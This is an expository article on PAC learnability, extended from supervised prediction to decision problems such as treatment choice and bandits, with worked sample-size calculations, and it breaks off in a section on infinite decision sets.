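# PAC learnability for decision problems: how much data an agent needs to choose well in every environment of a class

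## PAC learning in supervised prediction

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a mathematical framework for working out how many examples a learner needs to predict well with high probability. Leslie Valiant introduced it in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984). A PAC guarantee states how many examples are enough for the learner to find, with high probability, a nearly correct rule, whichever of a stated set of possibilities is the true one.

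The same kind of guarantee would be useful to an agent that has to act on what it has learned. For example, a clinic choosing between two treatments needs to know how many patients to observe before it commits to one, and that number has to be enough whichever treatment is better. PAC learning must be partly reworked to apply to such decisions. Prediction is the place to start because its theory is nearly complete for yes-or-no labels.

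### Examples, labels and hypotheses

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) introduces the framework with a newcomer to a Pacific island who has never eaten a papaya and wants to predict from a papaya's colour and softness whether it will be tasty. The newcomer buys a few papayas, notes these two features of each, and tastes them. Each papaya's label is 1 if it is tasty and 0 if not, and its features and label together make up one example. A hypothesis is a rule that gives a label to every possible papaya, such as "tasty if the softness is above this level". The hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules the newcomer will consider, and it must be fixed before the tasting starts.

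Papayas reach the market according to some probability distribution D. The newcomer doesn't know D and never has to estimate it. The theory assumes that the papayas in the sample are drawn independently from D and that future papayas come from D too. The error of a hypothesis is the probability that it mislabels a new papaya drawn from D.

The newcomer doesn't know D, so they can't compute that error, only the share of mistakes on the papayas already eaten. The obvious strategy, called empirical risk minimisation, is to pick the rule with the fewest mistakes on the sample. Without some restriction on H, this can fail badly. For example, the rule "tasty only if it exactly matches a tasty one I have already eaten" makes no mistakes on the sample, but if features vary continuously and half of all papayas are tasty, it is wrong half the time on new ones.

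### Valiant's definition

Valiant called a class of rules learnable if some algorithm, for every rule in the class and every distribution, outputs a rule with error at most 1/h with probability at least 1 − 1/h, in time polynomial in h and the size of the problem. Valiant used h to set both the error and the failure probability but remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise, and later authors adopted them. In the notation that is now standard, ε is the error tolerance and δ is the failure probability, so h = 20 corresponds to ε = δ = 0.05. A class H is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm and a function m(ε, δ) such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, m(ε, δ) examples are enough for the algorithm to output, with probability at least 1 − δ, a hypothesis with error at most ε. The smallest such function is the sample complexity.

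His version also gave the learner only positive examples, plus an oracle it could query about cases it chose, and required its rule to produce no false positives. Most later treatments drop these features. Many also ignore running time and count only examples, so a class can count as learnable even if no fast algorithm for learning it exists.

"Probably" allows for an unlucky sample. If 70% of the island's papayas are tasty, someone who tries three of them still has a 2.7% chance of getting three bad ones, and no learning method can correct for that using those three alone. "Approximately" allows for what a finite sample leaves out even without bad luck. Valiant illustrated this with an urn that holds marbles of S different types. He proved that, with probability at least 1 − 1/h, the types still unseen after 2h(S + ln h) draws make up less than 1/h of the urn. For ten types and h = 100,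 that is about 2,900 draws. The sample may well miss a rare type, but that type will then rarely appear in later draws.

The urn formula depends on the number of types but not on how common each one is, and the whole theory shares this feature. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues (1989), in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension*, call a class "uniformly learnable" when one sample size works for every target concept (the true rule) in the class and every distribution. Someone planning an experiment needs such a guarantee because they must choose the sample size before they know the target or the distribution.

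One example is the concept of a man of "medium build", meaning a weight between 150 and 185 pounds and a height between 5'4" and 6'0", which is a rectangle on a chart of weight against height. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains all the positive examples, so it can err only in the margin between its rectangle and the true one. The proof places four strips along the inner edges of the true rectangle, each thick enough to hold a probability of ε/4. If the sample has at least one man in every strip, the margin holds a probability of less than ε. A sample of (4/ε) ln(4/δ) men achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ, which comes to 351 men when ε and δ are both 0.05. The same sample size works whether the population is jockeys or basketball players, because the strips are defined by probability rather than by width in pounds or inches, and the examples and the test cases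 come from the same population.

### The bound for a finite class

Suppose H is finite and contains a perfect hypothesis (the realizable case). The learner picks any hypothesis that fits the whole sample, and at least one exists because the perfect hypothesis always fits. The learner fails only if it picks a hypothesis that fits the sample but has error above ε.

A given bad hypothesis gets one random example right with probability less than 1 − ε. It gets all n right with probability less than (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−εn). There are at most |H| bad hypotheses, and the chance that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their chances (the union bound). So the probability that any bad hypothesis survives is at most |H| e^(−εn). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for n gives

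n ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ).

Suppose the newcomer measures softness on a scale with 1,000 readings and considers 1,000 rules, each predicting that a papaya is tasty if its reading is above a different cutoff. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × ln(20,000), or 199 papayas. With a million rules, it would be 337. Cutting the failure probability δ to 0.005 raises the original 199 to 245, while halving the error tolerance ε raises it to 397. The bound is therefore much more sensitive to the error tolerance than to the failure probability or the number of rules.

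### VC dimension

On a continuous scale there are infinitely many cutoffs, so the formula gives no finite bound, but the class is still learnable. The learner's error exceeds ε only if the sample contains no papaya from the slice of probability ε just below the true cutoff, or none from the slice just above it. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David use this to derive a bound of (1/ε) ln(2/δ), which comes to 74 papayas, fewer than the formula gave for 1,000 rules. The formula overestimates the number needed because it counts the chance of being misled by each cutoff separately, even though neighbouring cutoffs agree on nearly every papaya.

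A better measure is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning 0s and 1s to those points, some hypothesis in the class produces exactly that assignment. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set the class can shatter. Cutoffs have VC dimension 1, because they can give a single papaya either label, but no cutoff labels the firmer of two papayas tasty and the softer one not tasty. Intervals ("tasty if the softness is between a and b") have VC dimension 2, because no interval contains the outer two of three points without also containing the middle one. The VC dimension equals the number of adjustable parameters in both cases, but a class built from sine waves has one parameter and infinite VC dimension.

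For binary labels, a class is PAC learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. Blumer and colleagues proved this, subject to a mild technical condition, by building on work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. They also give an example of a class that is not PAC learnable, the class of all finite unions of intervals. Unions of up to s intervals have VC dimension 2s, so the VC dimension of the whole class is infinite. A modest sample is enough when the true set is a union of two or three intervals, but the required size grows with the number of intervals, so no single sample size is enough for the whole class.

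The VC dimension d also determines, up to constants, how many samples are needed. In the realizable case, the best possible sample size is proportional to (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. In 2016, Steve Hanneke found the first learner that achieves this, using a rather involved construction. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, proved that a very simple learner also achieves it by splitting the sample into three, fitting a consistent hypothesis to each part, and taking a majority vote. Such results describe how the sample size scales but don't help in choosing one. The constant in their theorem is ten million, which for cutoffs would mean about 800 million papayas, although 74 are enough.

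### When no hypothesis is perfect

Two papayas of the same colour and softness can taste different, and then no rule based on colour and softness is perfect. Agnostic learning therefore requires only that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's error be at most ε above that of the best hypothesis in H. Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994), in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, chose the word "agnostic" because its root means "not known", and the designer no longer assumes that the truth takes a simple form. The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, since if ε = 0.05 and the best rule in H is wrong 30% of the time, a learner that is wrong 35% of the time still meets it.

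Learning takes more examples when every hypothesis makes some mistakes. In the realizable case, one mistake is enough to eliminate a hypothesis, and a hypothesis with error ε makes its first mistake after about 1/ε examples. When every hypothesis makes mistakes, the learner has to compare error rates. A rate measured on n examples fluctuates by roughly 1/√n, so distinguishing two rates that differ by ε, such as 30% and 35% for ε = 0.05, takes about 1/ε² examples.

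In a finite class, if every hypothesis's sample error is within ε/2 of its true error, then the hypothesis with the lowest sample error has a true error within ε of the lowest in the class. Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an average strays from its expected value, implies that a given hypothesis is off by more than ε/2 with probability at most 2e^(−nε²/2). Summing this bound over the class and requiring the total to be at most δ gives n ≥ 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε². For the 1,000 cutoffs, that is 8,478 papayas, compared with 199 before.

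The number of examples needed moves gradually from order 1/ε to order 1/ε² as L*, the error of the best hypothesis in the class, grows. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) established that the smallest achievable excess error after n examples is, up to constants, √(L*(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n. When L* is zero, only the second term remains, and the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε. It grows as 1/ε² once L* is well above ε, so the 1/ε rate still applies to a class whose best rule errs 1% of the time when the tolerance is 5%.

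Label noise and a class that lacks the true rule are also separate problems. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, studied noiseless labels that follow a fixed rule outside the class. If any two hypotheses disagree on at most K points, a learner can memorise the labels it has seen and use the best-fitting hypothesis elsewhere. The number of examples it needs then grows like 1/ε again, apart from logarithmic factors. This does not help with cutoffs on a continuous scale, because two different cutoffs disagree on infinitely many points, and the number of examples needed still grows like 1/ε².

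### Why some class is necessary

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why the learner cannot skip the choice of H and consider every possible rule. The version that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove applies to any learning algorithm and any sample size n smaller than half the number of possible instances. For each such algorithm and sample size, there is a distribution with a perfect labelling rule on which the algorithm has an error of at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

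The proof puts equal probability on 2n points and labels each one by a coin flip. A sample of n examples covers at most half the points, and the algorithm's prediction on each of the others is wrong with probability 1/2. Its expected error, averaged over all labellings, is therefore at least 1/4, so at least one labelling gives an expected error of 1/4 or more. Because error is at most 1, the error on that labelling is at least 1/8 with probability at least 1/7. The same argument applies to any class that shatters 2n points. For example, 199 examples are too few to learn a class of VC dimension 398 or more at ε = δ = 0.05, even if the class contains a perfect hypothesis.

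Researchers disagree about what the no-free-lunch theorem implies. Sutherland (2025), in *PAC Learning; No Free Lunch*, points out that the bad distribution depends on both the algorithm and the sample size, so there may be no single distribution on which an algorithm keeps failing however much data it gets. She connects the theorem with David Hume's problem of induction but rejects the idea that it undermines science, because the world is not a uniformly random labelling. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) argues that this sceptical reading treats algorithms as taking in only data. Many standard algorithms also take in a model, and it is fair to judge them by how well they do relative to that model.

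PAC theory does not help determine whether a model is a good one. Sutherland shows this by taking a class of sensible rules for classifying papayas and reversing every rule's verdict on the same arbitrary list of papayas. The new class is nonsense, but its VC dimension is unchanged. A low VC dimension means that the hypotheses resemble one another, but they may all be implausible.

### From predictions to decisions

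The natural measure for a decision is utility rather than error rate. Error rate counts every wrong label equally, but serving a rotten papaya to guests is worse than throwing out a good one. The loss is the expected utility of the best available decision minus that of the decision chosen. This is the smallest of the changes, since the agnostic bound for finite classes already holds for any loss between 0 and 1. David Haussler had recast the PAC model in decision-theoretic terms by 1992.

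The class also has a different meaning in a decision problem. In the realizable model, H specifies both the rules the learner may output and how the world may produce labels. Kearns and colleagues had already separated these roles, using one class for what the world may be like and another for the rules that set the standard of comparison. A decision problem requires this separation, because a rule that perfectly predicts which patients will recover under their present treatment does not show a clinic who would have recovered under the other one. The model class, M, must therefore be a set of environments, each a full description of how observations and utilities depend on what the agent does.

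The agent's choices may also determine what it sees. In the papaya model, D supplies the examples regardless of what the newcomer believes. A real shopper tastes only the papayas she buys. If she stops buying green papayas after two bad ones, she gets no more evidence about them, and her opinion can stay wrong indefinitely.

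## Stating the learnability requirement for a decision problem

To determine how many patients it should observe before committing to a treatment, the clinic must first specify the decisions it can choose, the environments the guarantee has to cover, the utility of each outcome, how the data arise, the largest shortfall it will accept (ε), and the largest probability it will accept of exceeding that shortfall (δ). Changing any of these can change the number of patients required, and for some changes no finite number is enough.

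Most of this list is older than PAC learning. The statistician Abraham Wald developed statistical decision theory between 1939 and 1950. His theory starts with a decision maker who must choose an action without knowing the "state of nature", a feature of the environment that affects how well each action turns out. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (Manski, 2026) applies this theory to a choice between treatments A and B. A state of nature is then a pair of illness probabilities, one for each treatment, and the state space is the set of pairs that the decision maker considers possible.

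In the clinic example, recovery has utility 1 and any other outcome has utility 0, so an environment can be described by a pair of recovery rates, such as 60% under A and 70% under B. Choosing A in that environment has a shortfall of 0.1. The model class M might contain every possible pair, or only the pairs that earlier research has not ruled out.

### How the agent gets its data

*The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making* (Foster, Kakade and colleagues, 2021) sets out a protocol that covers most problems of this kind. In each round the agent tries a decision π, and the environment E draws a reward and an observation from a probability distribution E(π). The agent knows the class M but not which member is the real environment. The expected utility of a decision, U(π, E), is its average reward in E.

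In a bandit problem the agent observes only the reward. For example, the clinic gives a patient treatment A and sees whether that patient recovers. The protocol also covers problems with many steps if the agent's decision in each round is a whole policy. The reward is then the total over one run of the policy, and the observation is the full record of the run. A data point in such a problem is a complete run, which may contain hundreds of actions.

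*List Replicable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard kinds of access to an environment in problems with many steps. In the first, the agent has to run whole policies from the starting state. In the second, it can use a simulator to see the result of any action in any state, including states it would struggle to reach by acting. A sample size worked out for an agent with a simulator doesn't carry over to an agent without one.

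The protocol does not specify how to score the agent. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) distinguishes two options. Regret adds up the shortfalls of all the decisions the agent tries. A PAC guarantee counts only the shortfall of one final decision, which the agent chooses after the last round. The PAC version suits a clinic that runs a small trial and then treats thousands of patients, but it is a poor fit if the trial includes most of the patients the clinic will ever treat.

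For bandit problems, the same classes are learnable whether the agent must find a near-optimal action or keep its regret low. Hanneke and Wang (2024), in *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits*, restate a theorem that an agent can find a near-optimal action within a bounded number of rounds if and only if it can drive its average regret per round to zero at a rate that holds across the whole class. The choice of requirement does affect which algorithm is best, because Brukhim, Pacchiano and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Bandit Learning*, prove that no single algorithm can achieve both the smallest possible number of trials and the smallest possible regret.

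All of this assumes the environment stays the same from round to round. If an adversary can pick a new payoff function every round, the agent has no fixed best action. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Adversarial Noisy Bandits* (2026) therefore defines learnability through regret, which must grow more slowly than the number of rounds.

### The definition

Brukhim and colleagues define learnability for bandit problems, and the definition extends directly to decisions of any kind. A model class M is learnable if there are one learning rule A and one function m(ε, δ) such that, in every environment in M, m(ε, δ) data points leave a shortfall of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. Write U*(E) for the highest expected utility that any decision can achieve or approach in E, and π̂ for the decision that A outputs after m(ε, δ) data points. With ∃ for "there exists" and ∀ for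 "for every", the definition is

∃A ∃m ∀ε, δ ∀E ∈ M: Pr[U*(E) − U(π̂, E) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ.

The order of the quantifiers matters, and one can read the formula as a game. A planner first names a learning rule and a sample-size function. An opponent who has seen both then picks the tolerance, the failure probability and the environment. The class is learnable if the planner can choose a rule and a function that meet the requirement whatever the opponent picks.

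If the opponent has to reveal the environment E after the planner names the rule but before the planner names the sample size, the requirement becomes pointwise learnability. One rule must still work in every environment, but the amount of data it needs can vary across environments without bound. If the opponent has to reveal E before the planner names the rule, the requirement is trivial, because the planner can name the rule "always choose the decision that is best in E", which needs no data.

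"Uniform" here means that one sample size works for every environment. Uniform-PAC is a different guarantee, which covers all error tolerances in a single run, as *Uniform Last-Iterate Guarantee for Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

Wald judged a rule by its average result over repeated samples, and some definitions of learnability likewise limit the average shortfall instead of using ε and δ. When utilities lie between 0 and 1, the same classes are learnable under both versions. A rule that meets the PAC requirement with ε = δ = 0.05 has an average shortfall of at most 0.0975, because the shortfall is at most 0.05 in 95% of samples and at most 1 in the rest. Conversely, a rule with an average shortfall of at most 0.0025 meets the same PAC requirement, because shortfalls above 0.05 in more than 5% of samples would push the average above 0.0025.

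### Betting on a coin

A coin lands heads with an unknown probability p. The agent watches some tosses and then bets on the next one, receiving 1 if right and 0 if wrong. Each value of p is an environment, and M contains all of them. A bet on heads has expected utility p and a bet on tails has 1 − p, so the worse bet has a shortfall of |2p − 1|.

Suppose the agent must name a coin's more likely side with a failure probability of at most 0.05. No fixed number of tosses is enough for every coin. If p, the probability of heads, is 0.501, heads is in the majority after 1,001 tosses only about 52.5% of the time. More tosses would eventually be enough for this coin, but a coin with p = 0.50001 would need even more. For any fixed number of tosses, a coin with p just above 1/2 and a coin with p just below it produce almost the same distribution of results. A rule that names heads 95% of the time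 for the first coin will therefore name heads nearly as often for the second, where the right answer is tails.

Chen, Li and Qiao (2016), in *Towards Instance Optimal Bounds for Best Arm Identification*, treat the general version of this problem: deciding whether an unknown mean lies above or below a fixed value. The number of samples needed grows at least as fast as one over the square of the gap between the mean and that value. They point out that the samples needed to identify the best action cannot be bounded in terms of the number of actions and δ alone, because the gaps between the actions' means can be arbitrarily small.

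Choosing a good bet is much easier than naming the more likely side. With an error tolerance of 0.05, either bet is acceptable if p lies between 0.475 and 0.525. For every other coin, p differs from 1/2 by more than 0.025, and enough tosses to reliably detect a bias of 0.025 are also enough to detect any larger one. The number of tosses needed depends on ε and δ but not on p, so the class is learnable.

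The agent still bets on the wrong side of nearly fair coins almost half the time, but it loses little by doing so. As *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains, Manski proved in 2007 that, with two options, the expected shortfall is the probability of choosing the worse one times the loss from choosing it. For p = 0.501 and 1,001 tosses, the shortfall is 0.475 × 0.002, or about 0.001.

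*Fixed Confidence Best Arm Identification in the Bayesian Setting* (Jang, Komiyama and Yamazaki, 2024) gives a more practical example with three web designs. If the designs retain 90%, 50% and 10% of users, the best one is easy to find. If they retain 90%, 89% and 10%, finding the best takes about 1,600 times as many users, because the gap between the top two is 40 times smaller. The site's owner may be happy with the 89% design.

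### One paying action among infinitely many

Allowing some error does not make every class PAC learnable. Suppose the agent can choose among infinitely many actions, numbered 1, 2, 3, and so on. In environment k, action k always gives a reward of 1 and every other action always gives 0, so the rewards have no noise. An agent that tries the actions in order finds the rewarded one after k trials, for every k, so the class is pointwise learnable.

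It is not uniformly learnable, because k has no upper limit. Suppose a rule makes at most m trials before its final choice, and the paying action is placed uniformly at random among the first N. Each trial that returns zero only rules out the action tried. The rule can try m actions and choose one more at the end, so it succeeds with probability at most (m + 1)/N. This is an average over N environments, so in at least one of them the rule does no better. With 99 trials and 1,000 actions, the rule has at most a 10% chance of success in some environment.

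A success probability of 95% therefore requires at least 0.95N − 1 trials, which is 9 trials for ten actions and 949,999 for a million. With infinitely many actions, no finite number of trials is enough. Hanneke and Wang call this class "singletons" and give it as an example of a class that is not learnable.

In the class with one rewarded action, a larger tolerance doesn't help, since every wrong action has a shortfall of 1 however large k is. The coin class is learnable because the coins that are hard to tell apart are also the ones on which a wrong action has a small shortfall.

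A small change to this class shows why the specification has to include how the data arise. Suppose the class also has an action 0, whose payoff in environment k is 1/(k + 1). Without noise, one try of action 0 is enough to identify the environment, since a payoff of 0.01 means that k is 99. If every payoff has random noise with a standard deviation of 1, however, telling a payoff of 1/1,000 from one of 1/1,001 takes on the order of a trillion tries. The agent then does better to test the other actions in turn, and the number of trials again has no upper limit. Brukhim and colleagues proved that some classes of this kind can be learned with a single query without noise but are unlearnable with it.

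### Averaging over a prior

One can assign a probability to each environment and require success only on average, rather than in the worst case. *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice* (2021) contrasts this approach, which maximises average welfare under a subjective distribution, with minimising the largest regret over all states.

Suppose the agent believes that the paying action is number 1 with probability 1/2, number 2 with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. The first five actions together have a probability of about 97%, so the agent can meet a 95% requirement by trying four of them and choosing the fifth if none of the four pays. Any other prior also puts at least 95% of its probability on some finite set of actions, so a finite number of trials is always enough. But this agent always fails if the paying action is number 6.

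How much data an agent saves by averaging over a prior, instead of having to choose well in every environment, depends on the prior. Foster, Kakade and colleagues show that with finitely many decisions, and under some technical conditions, the lowest regret an agent can achieve under the least favourable prior equals the lowest it can guarantee in the worst environment, so averaging over that prior would save no data.

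Jang and colleagues found a much larger difference when the agent has to name the exact best action. They assume normally distributed payoffs and a normal prior over each action's mean. Under these assumptions, any rule that is right with probability 1 − δ in every environment with a unique best action needs infinitely many samples on average over the prior. If the two best actions differ by Δ in mean payoff, telling them apart takes about 1/Δ² samples. The prior probability of a gap smaller than Δ is roughly proportional to Δ, so these environments alone add about 1/Δ to the average, which grows without bound as Δ shrinks.

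If the rule only has to be right on average over the prior, it can give up on close calls, and a finite number of samples is enough. However, that number grows roughly in proportion to 1/δ instead of ln(1/δ). An error tolerance also removes the infinite average, without requiring a prior, but Jang and colleagues object that a reasonable tolerance is often hard to choose in advance.

### Knowing when to stop

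An agent with only a pointwise guarantee can't fix its sample size in advance, but it may be able to recognise when it has enough data. *Open Problem* (2023) describes algorithms for finding the best action that consist of a sampling rule, a stopping rule and a decision rule. The stopping rule uses the data so far to determine whether to continue. In the class where only one action can give a payoff of 1, the agent stops the first time it receives that payoff. An agent that has to name a coin's more likely side can keep tossing until the results rule out a fair coin at the chosen confidence level. It will eventually stop for every coin that isn't exactly fair, but it can't tell beforehand whether that will take a hundred tosses or a billion.

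In some classes even this is impossible. *On the Learning Curves of Revenue Maximization* (Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2026) studies a seller who prices an item after seeing how much each of n past buyers was willing to pay. If the seller considers only prices below log n and picks the one that would have earned the most from the past buyers, expected revenue approaches the best possible for every distribution of valuations. But for any rule and any rate of convergence, there is some distribution, even with finite best possible revenue, on which the rule converges no faster than that rate.

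Suppose every past buyer valued the item at exactly 1. If all buyers do, the best price is 1. But if a small fraction q of buyers would pay 2/q, a price of 2/q would earn an average of 2 per buyer, twice as much as a price of 1. A seller who has seen n buyers can't rule out the second case if q is much smaller than 1/n.

Suppose the seller has a stopping rule that works when all buyers value the item at 1, so it almost always stops within some number of buyers and sets a price close to 1. If q is small enough, the seller will almost certainly meet no rich buyer among them, and will set the same price even when the best price is 2/q. So no rule can be sure to stop and also be right 95% of the time in every environment. The seller's revenue does converge to the best possible, but the seller never finds out how close it is.

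*The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019) makes a similar distinction for bandit problems. A PAC algorithm has to declare that it has found a good action, while a weaker definition requires only that the algorithm start recommending one at some point. Meeting the weaker definition can take far fewer samples when many actions are good, because the algorithm may find a good action long before it can verify that no other action is much better.

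### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

In *A Theory of Universal Learning* (2020), Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues argue that uniform guarantees are too pessimistic to explain learning in practice. The worst case can change with the sample size, as Sutherland noted of the no-free-lunch theorem, whereas a real learner faces one environment and can keep collecting data from it. Bousquet and colleagues cite experiments from the early 1990s in which error fell much faster than PAC theory predicts.

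The coin bet shows how large the difference can be. After 100 tosses, the coin with the largest expected shortfall lands heads (or tails) about 53.8% of the time, and its expected shortfall is about 0.017. After 10,000 tosses, the worst coin is one that lands heads (or tails) about 50.4% of the time, and its expected shortfall is about 0.0017. By then, an agent betting on the 53.8% coin has less than a one in a trillion chance of choosing the wrong side. The expected shortfall for each coin falls exponentially with the number of tosses n, but the worst case over all coins falls only like 1/√n.

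Bousquet and colleagues therefore study universal rates. A class is universally learnable at rate R(n) if one learning rule has an expected error of at most C·R(cn) in every environment, where the constants C and c may depend on the environment. A uniform rate requires the same constants everywhere. For yes-or-no prediction with a perfect hypothesis, they proved that every class with at least three hypotheses has one of three optimal universal rates: exponential, 1/n, or arbitrarily slow. Finite classes are learnable at an exponential rate, and cutoffs on a continuous scale are learnable at rate 1/n. Some classes that are not PAC learnable still have an exponential universal rate. Hanneke and Xu (2024) found in *Universal Rates of Empirical Risk Minimization* that a learner who picks a hypothesis that fits the sample can also have a fourth rate, log(n)/n.

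The same approach gives more encouraging results for the seller. If some finite price achieves the best revenue, Hanneke, Kalavasis and colleagues obtain a universal rate close to 1/√n. If valuations also come in discrete steps, such as whole cents, the rate is nearly exponential, which is faster than any uniform guarantee can be.

An agent can't use a universal rate to decide when to stop, because it doesn't know the constants. In the class with one paying action, for example, an agent that tries the actions in order has a shortfall of at most e^(k−n) after n trials in environment k, so the class has an exponential universal rate with C = e^k. But after trying 1,000 actions without success, the agent can't tell whether it needs one more trial or a million. Bousquet and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can't predict how quickly it will converge when the rate is arbitrarily slow. The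 same is true of an exponential rate if the constants are unknown. Of these guarantees, only a uniform one gives a sample size in advance that is enough in every environment of the class.

This matters less in supervised prediction, where a learner can test its current hypothesis on fresh examples. If the class contains a perfect hypothesis, the lowest possible error is zero, so the measured error equals the shortfall and the learner can stop once it is small enough. An agent can measure the utility of its current decision in the same way, but the shortfall also depends on the utility of the best decision, which the agent may never have tried. The seller can learn that a price of 1 earns 1 per buyer without learning whether some other price would earn 2. The agent looking for the one rewarded action avoids this problem only because it knows from the start that the best payoff is 1.

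A learner can sometimes have both a universal and a uniform guarantee. *Reconciling Universal and Uniform Learning with Q-Aggregation* (Høgsgaard, Rebeschini and Wegel, 2026) studies how to predict a number between 0 and 1 almost as well as the best predictor on a given list, with squared error as the loss. Picking the predictor that did best on the sample gives an exponential universal rate but falls short of the best uniform rate. Q-aggregation, which blends several predictors, achieves both rates if the list is finite. For countably infinite lists, the paper proves that a trade-off between the two is unavoidable.

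## Calculating the sample size when data arrive regardless of the agent's choices

Under a uniform guarantee, one sample size is enough for the whole model class, but the agent still has to calculate it. This is easiest in the case closest to supervised prediction, where each data point shows the payoff of every action and the agent's choices don't affect what it sees. For example, someone who bets on horse races can look up the finishing order of any race, whether or not she bet on it, and work out what every possible bet would have paid.

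### A bound for a finite number of actions

Suppose the agent has K actions with payoffs between 0 and 1, and n independent data points from the same environment, each showing all K payoffs. It picks the action with the highest average payoff in the data. It can choose badly if these averages overstate the value of a poor action or understate the value of the best one.

The argument for agnostic learning with a finite class carries over, with actions in place of hypotheses. If all K averages are within ε/2 of the actions' expected utilities, the shortfall is at most ε. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, this happens with probability at least 1 − δ if

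n ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2K/δ).

For ten actions and ε = δ = 0.05, that is 4,794 data points. K appears only inside a logarithm, so a million actions would need 14,004. The payoffs of different actions on the same data point can be correlated in any way, because the union bound doesn't require independence.

A small change to the proof reduces the data required. The agent makes a bad choice only if a bad action's average catches up with the best action's average, so we can apply Hoeffding's inequality directly to the best action's payoff minus the bad action's. This difference lies between −1 and 1 and has a mean above ε, so each bad action catches up with probability at most e^(−nε²/2). There are at most K − 1 bad actions, so (2/ε²) ln((K − 1)/δ) data points are enough, which is 4,155 for ten actions.

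### Counting decisions instead of environments

The formula has no term for the number of environments in M. The bettor may consider infinitely many probability distributions over race results, but she does not have to identify the correct one. She needs only K accurate averages, and Hoeffding's inequality gives the same bound on their errors in every environment.

K can also leave out actions that aren't best in any environment, because the agent can ignore them. With three environments, K is therefore at most 3, even if the agent has infinitely many actions to choose from, so 3,830 data points are enough. Ruling out environments reduces K only if some action is no longer best in any of those that remain, but it can still make the problem easier by removing environments where the top actions are nearly tied.

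The formula gives a sufficient sample size, which may be far larger than necessary. For example, in the class where one action among infinitely many always has payoff 1, K is infinite, so the formula gives no bound. But if each data point showed every action's payoff, one data point would be enough to identify that action. The class is unlearnable only when the agent has to try actions one at a time.

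### How many data points are necessary

One can show that some number of data points is necessary by finding two environments that produce similar data but require different decisions. In the coin bet, one coin could land heads slightly more than 52.5% of the time and the other slightly less than 47.5%. The wrong bet then has a shortfall just above 0.05, so a rule must bet on heads for the first coin and on tails for the second, each with probability at least 95%.

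For each sequence of tosses, the rule makes one bet, which is wrong for one of the two coins. If the two coins produce a sequence with probabilities P and Q, that sequence adds at least min(P, Q) to the sum of the rule's two failure probabilities. The total of min(P, Q) over all sequences measures how much the two distributions overlap. If this overlap is more than 2δ, every rule fails with probability greater than δ on at least one of the coins.

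The overlap shrinks with the number of tosses, but only slowly. The product PQ equals min(P, Q) × max(P, Q), and the maxima add up to at most 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the square of the sum of √(PQ) is therefore at most twice the overlap. By Jensen's inequality, the same square is at least e^(−nD), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much evidence one toss gives on average about which coin it is. Together these give

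overlap ≥ ½ e^(−nD).

For these two coins D is about 0.005, so the overlap can't fall to 0.1 before n reaches 322. Calculating the square directly gives 0.9975ⁿ, which raises the lower bound to 643. In general D is about 2ε², so the number of tosses must grow at least in proportion to ln(1/δ)/ε² for small δ. The upper bound grows in the same way, so no rule can avoid the 1/ε² growth.

The exact requirement is higher than either lower bound. Majority vote bets as if the tosses came from the coin more likely to produce them, so its two failure probabilities add up to exactly the overlap, the smallest sum any rule can achieve on this pair. Majority vote needs about 1,080 tosses to bring each failure probability down to 5%. These are the hardest coins for which the choice of bet matters, so 1,080 is roughly the sample complexity of the whole coin class at ε = δ = 0.05.

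| Calculation for the coin bet | Tosses |
|---|---|
| Lower bound from the Kullback–Leibler divergence | 322 |
| Number that majority vote really needs | about 1,080 |
| Hoeffding's inequality applied to majority vote | 2,397 |
| General formula with K = 2 | 3,506 |

Hoeffding's inequality is loose because it has to hold for every bounded payoff and every sample size. After 1,080 tosses, it gives an upper bound of 26% on the chance of failure, although the real chance is 5%. The general formula is looser still because it counts errors in the averages for heads and tails as two separate risks, even though each average is one minus the other.

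A planner who uses the general formula collects more than three times as much data as necessary, and majority vote then gives the wrong bet on the 52.5% coin only about 0.15% of the time. The excess is harmless if the data are old race results, but it matters if each data point is a patient, and then it is worth calculating the failure probability exactly or simulating it. Collecting too little data is worse. After 322 tosses, majority vote would still give the wrong bet on that coin about 18% of the time.

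The clinic can make a similar calculation if it relies on someone else's trial that randomly assigned equal numbers of patients to each treatment. Each patient shows the result of only one treatment, but the data still don't depend on the clinic's choices. Hoeffding's inequality gives 1,199 patients per treatment, or 2,398 in all. A normal approximation gives about 540 per treatment, or 1,080 in all, as for the coin.

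### Infinite sets of decisions

Suppose a grid operator schedules tomorrow's electricity supply, q, as a fraction of capacity. If demand is y, the operator's utility is 1 − |q − y|. The operator observes demand regardless of what it scheduled, so it can use each past day to calculate how well every schedule would have done. But q can be any number between 0 and 1, so K is infinite.

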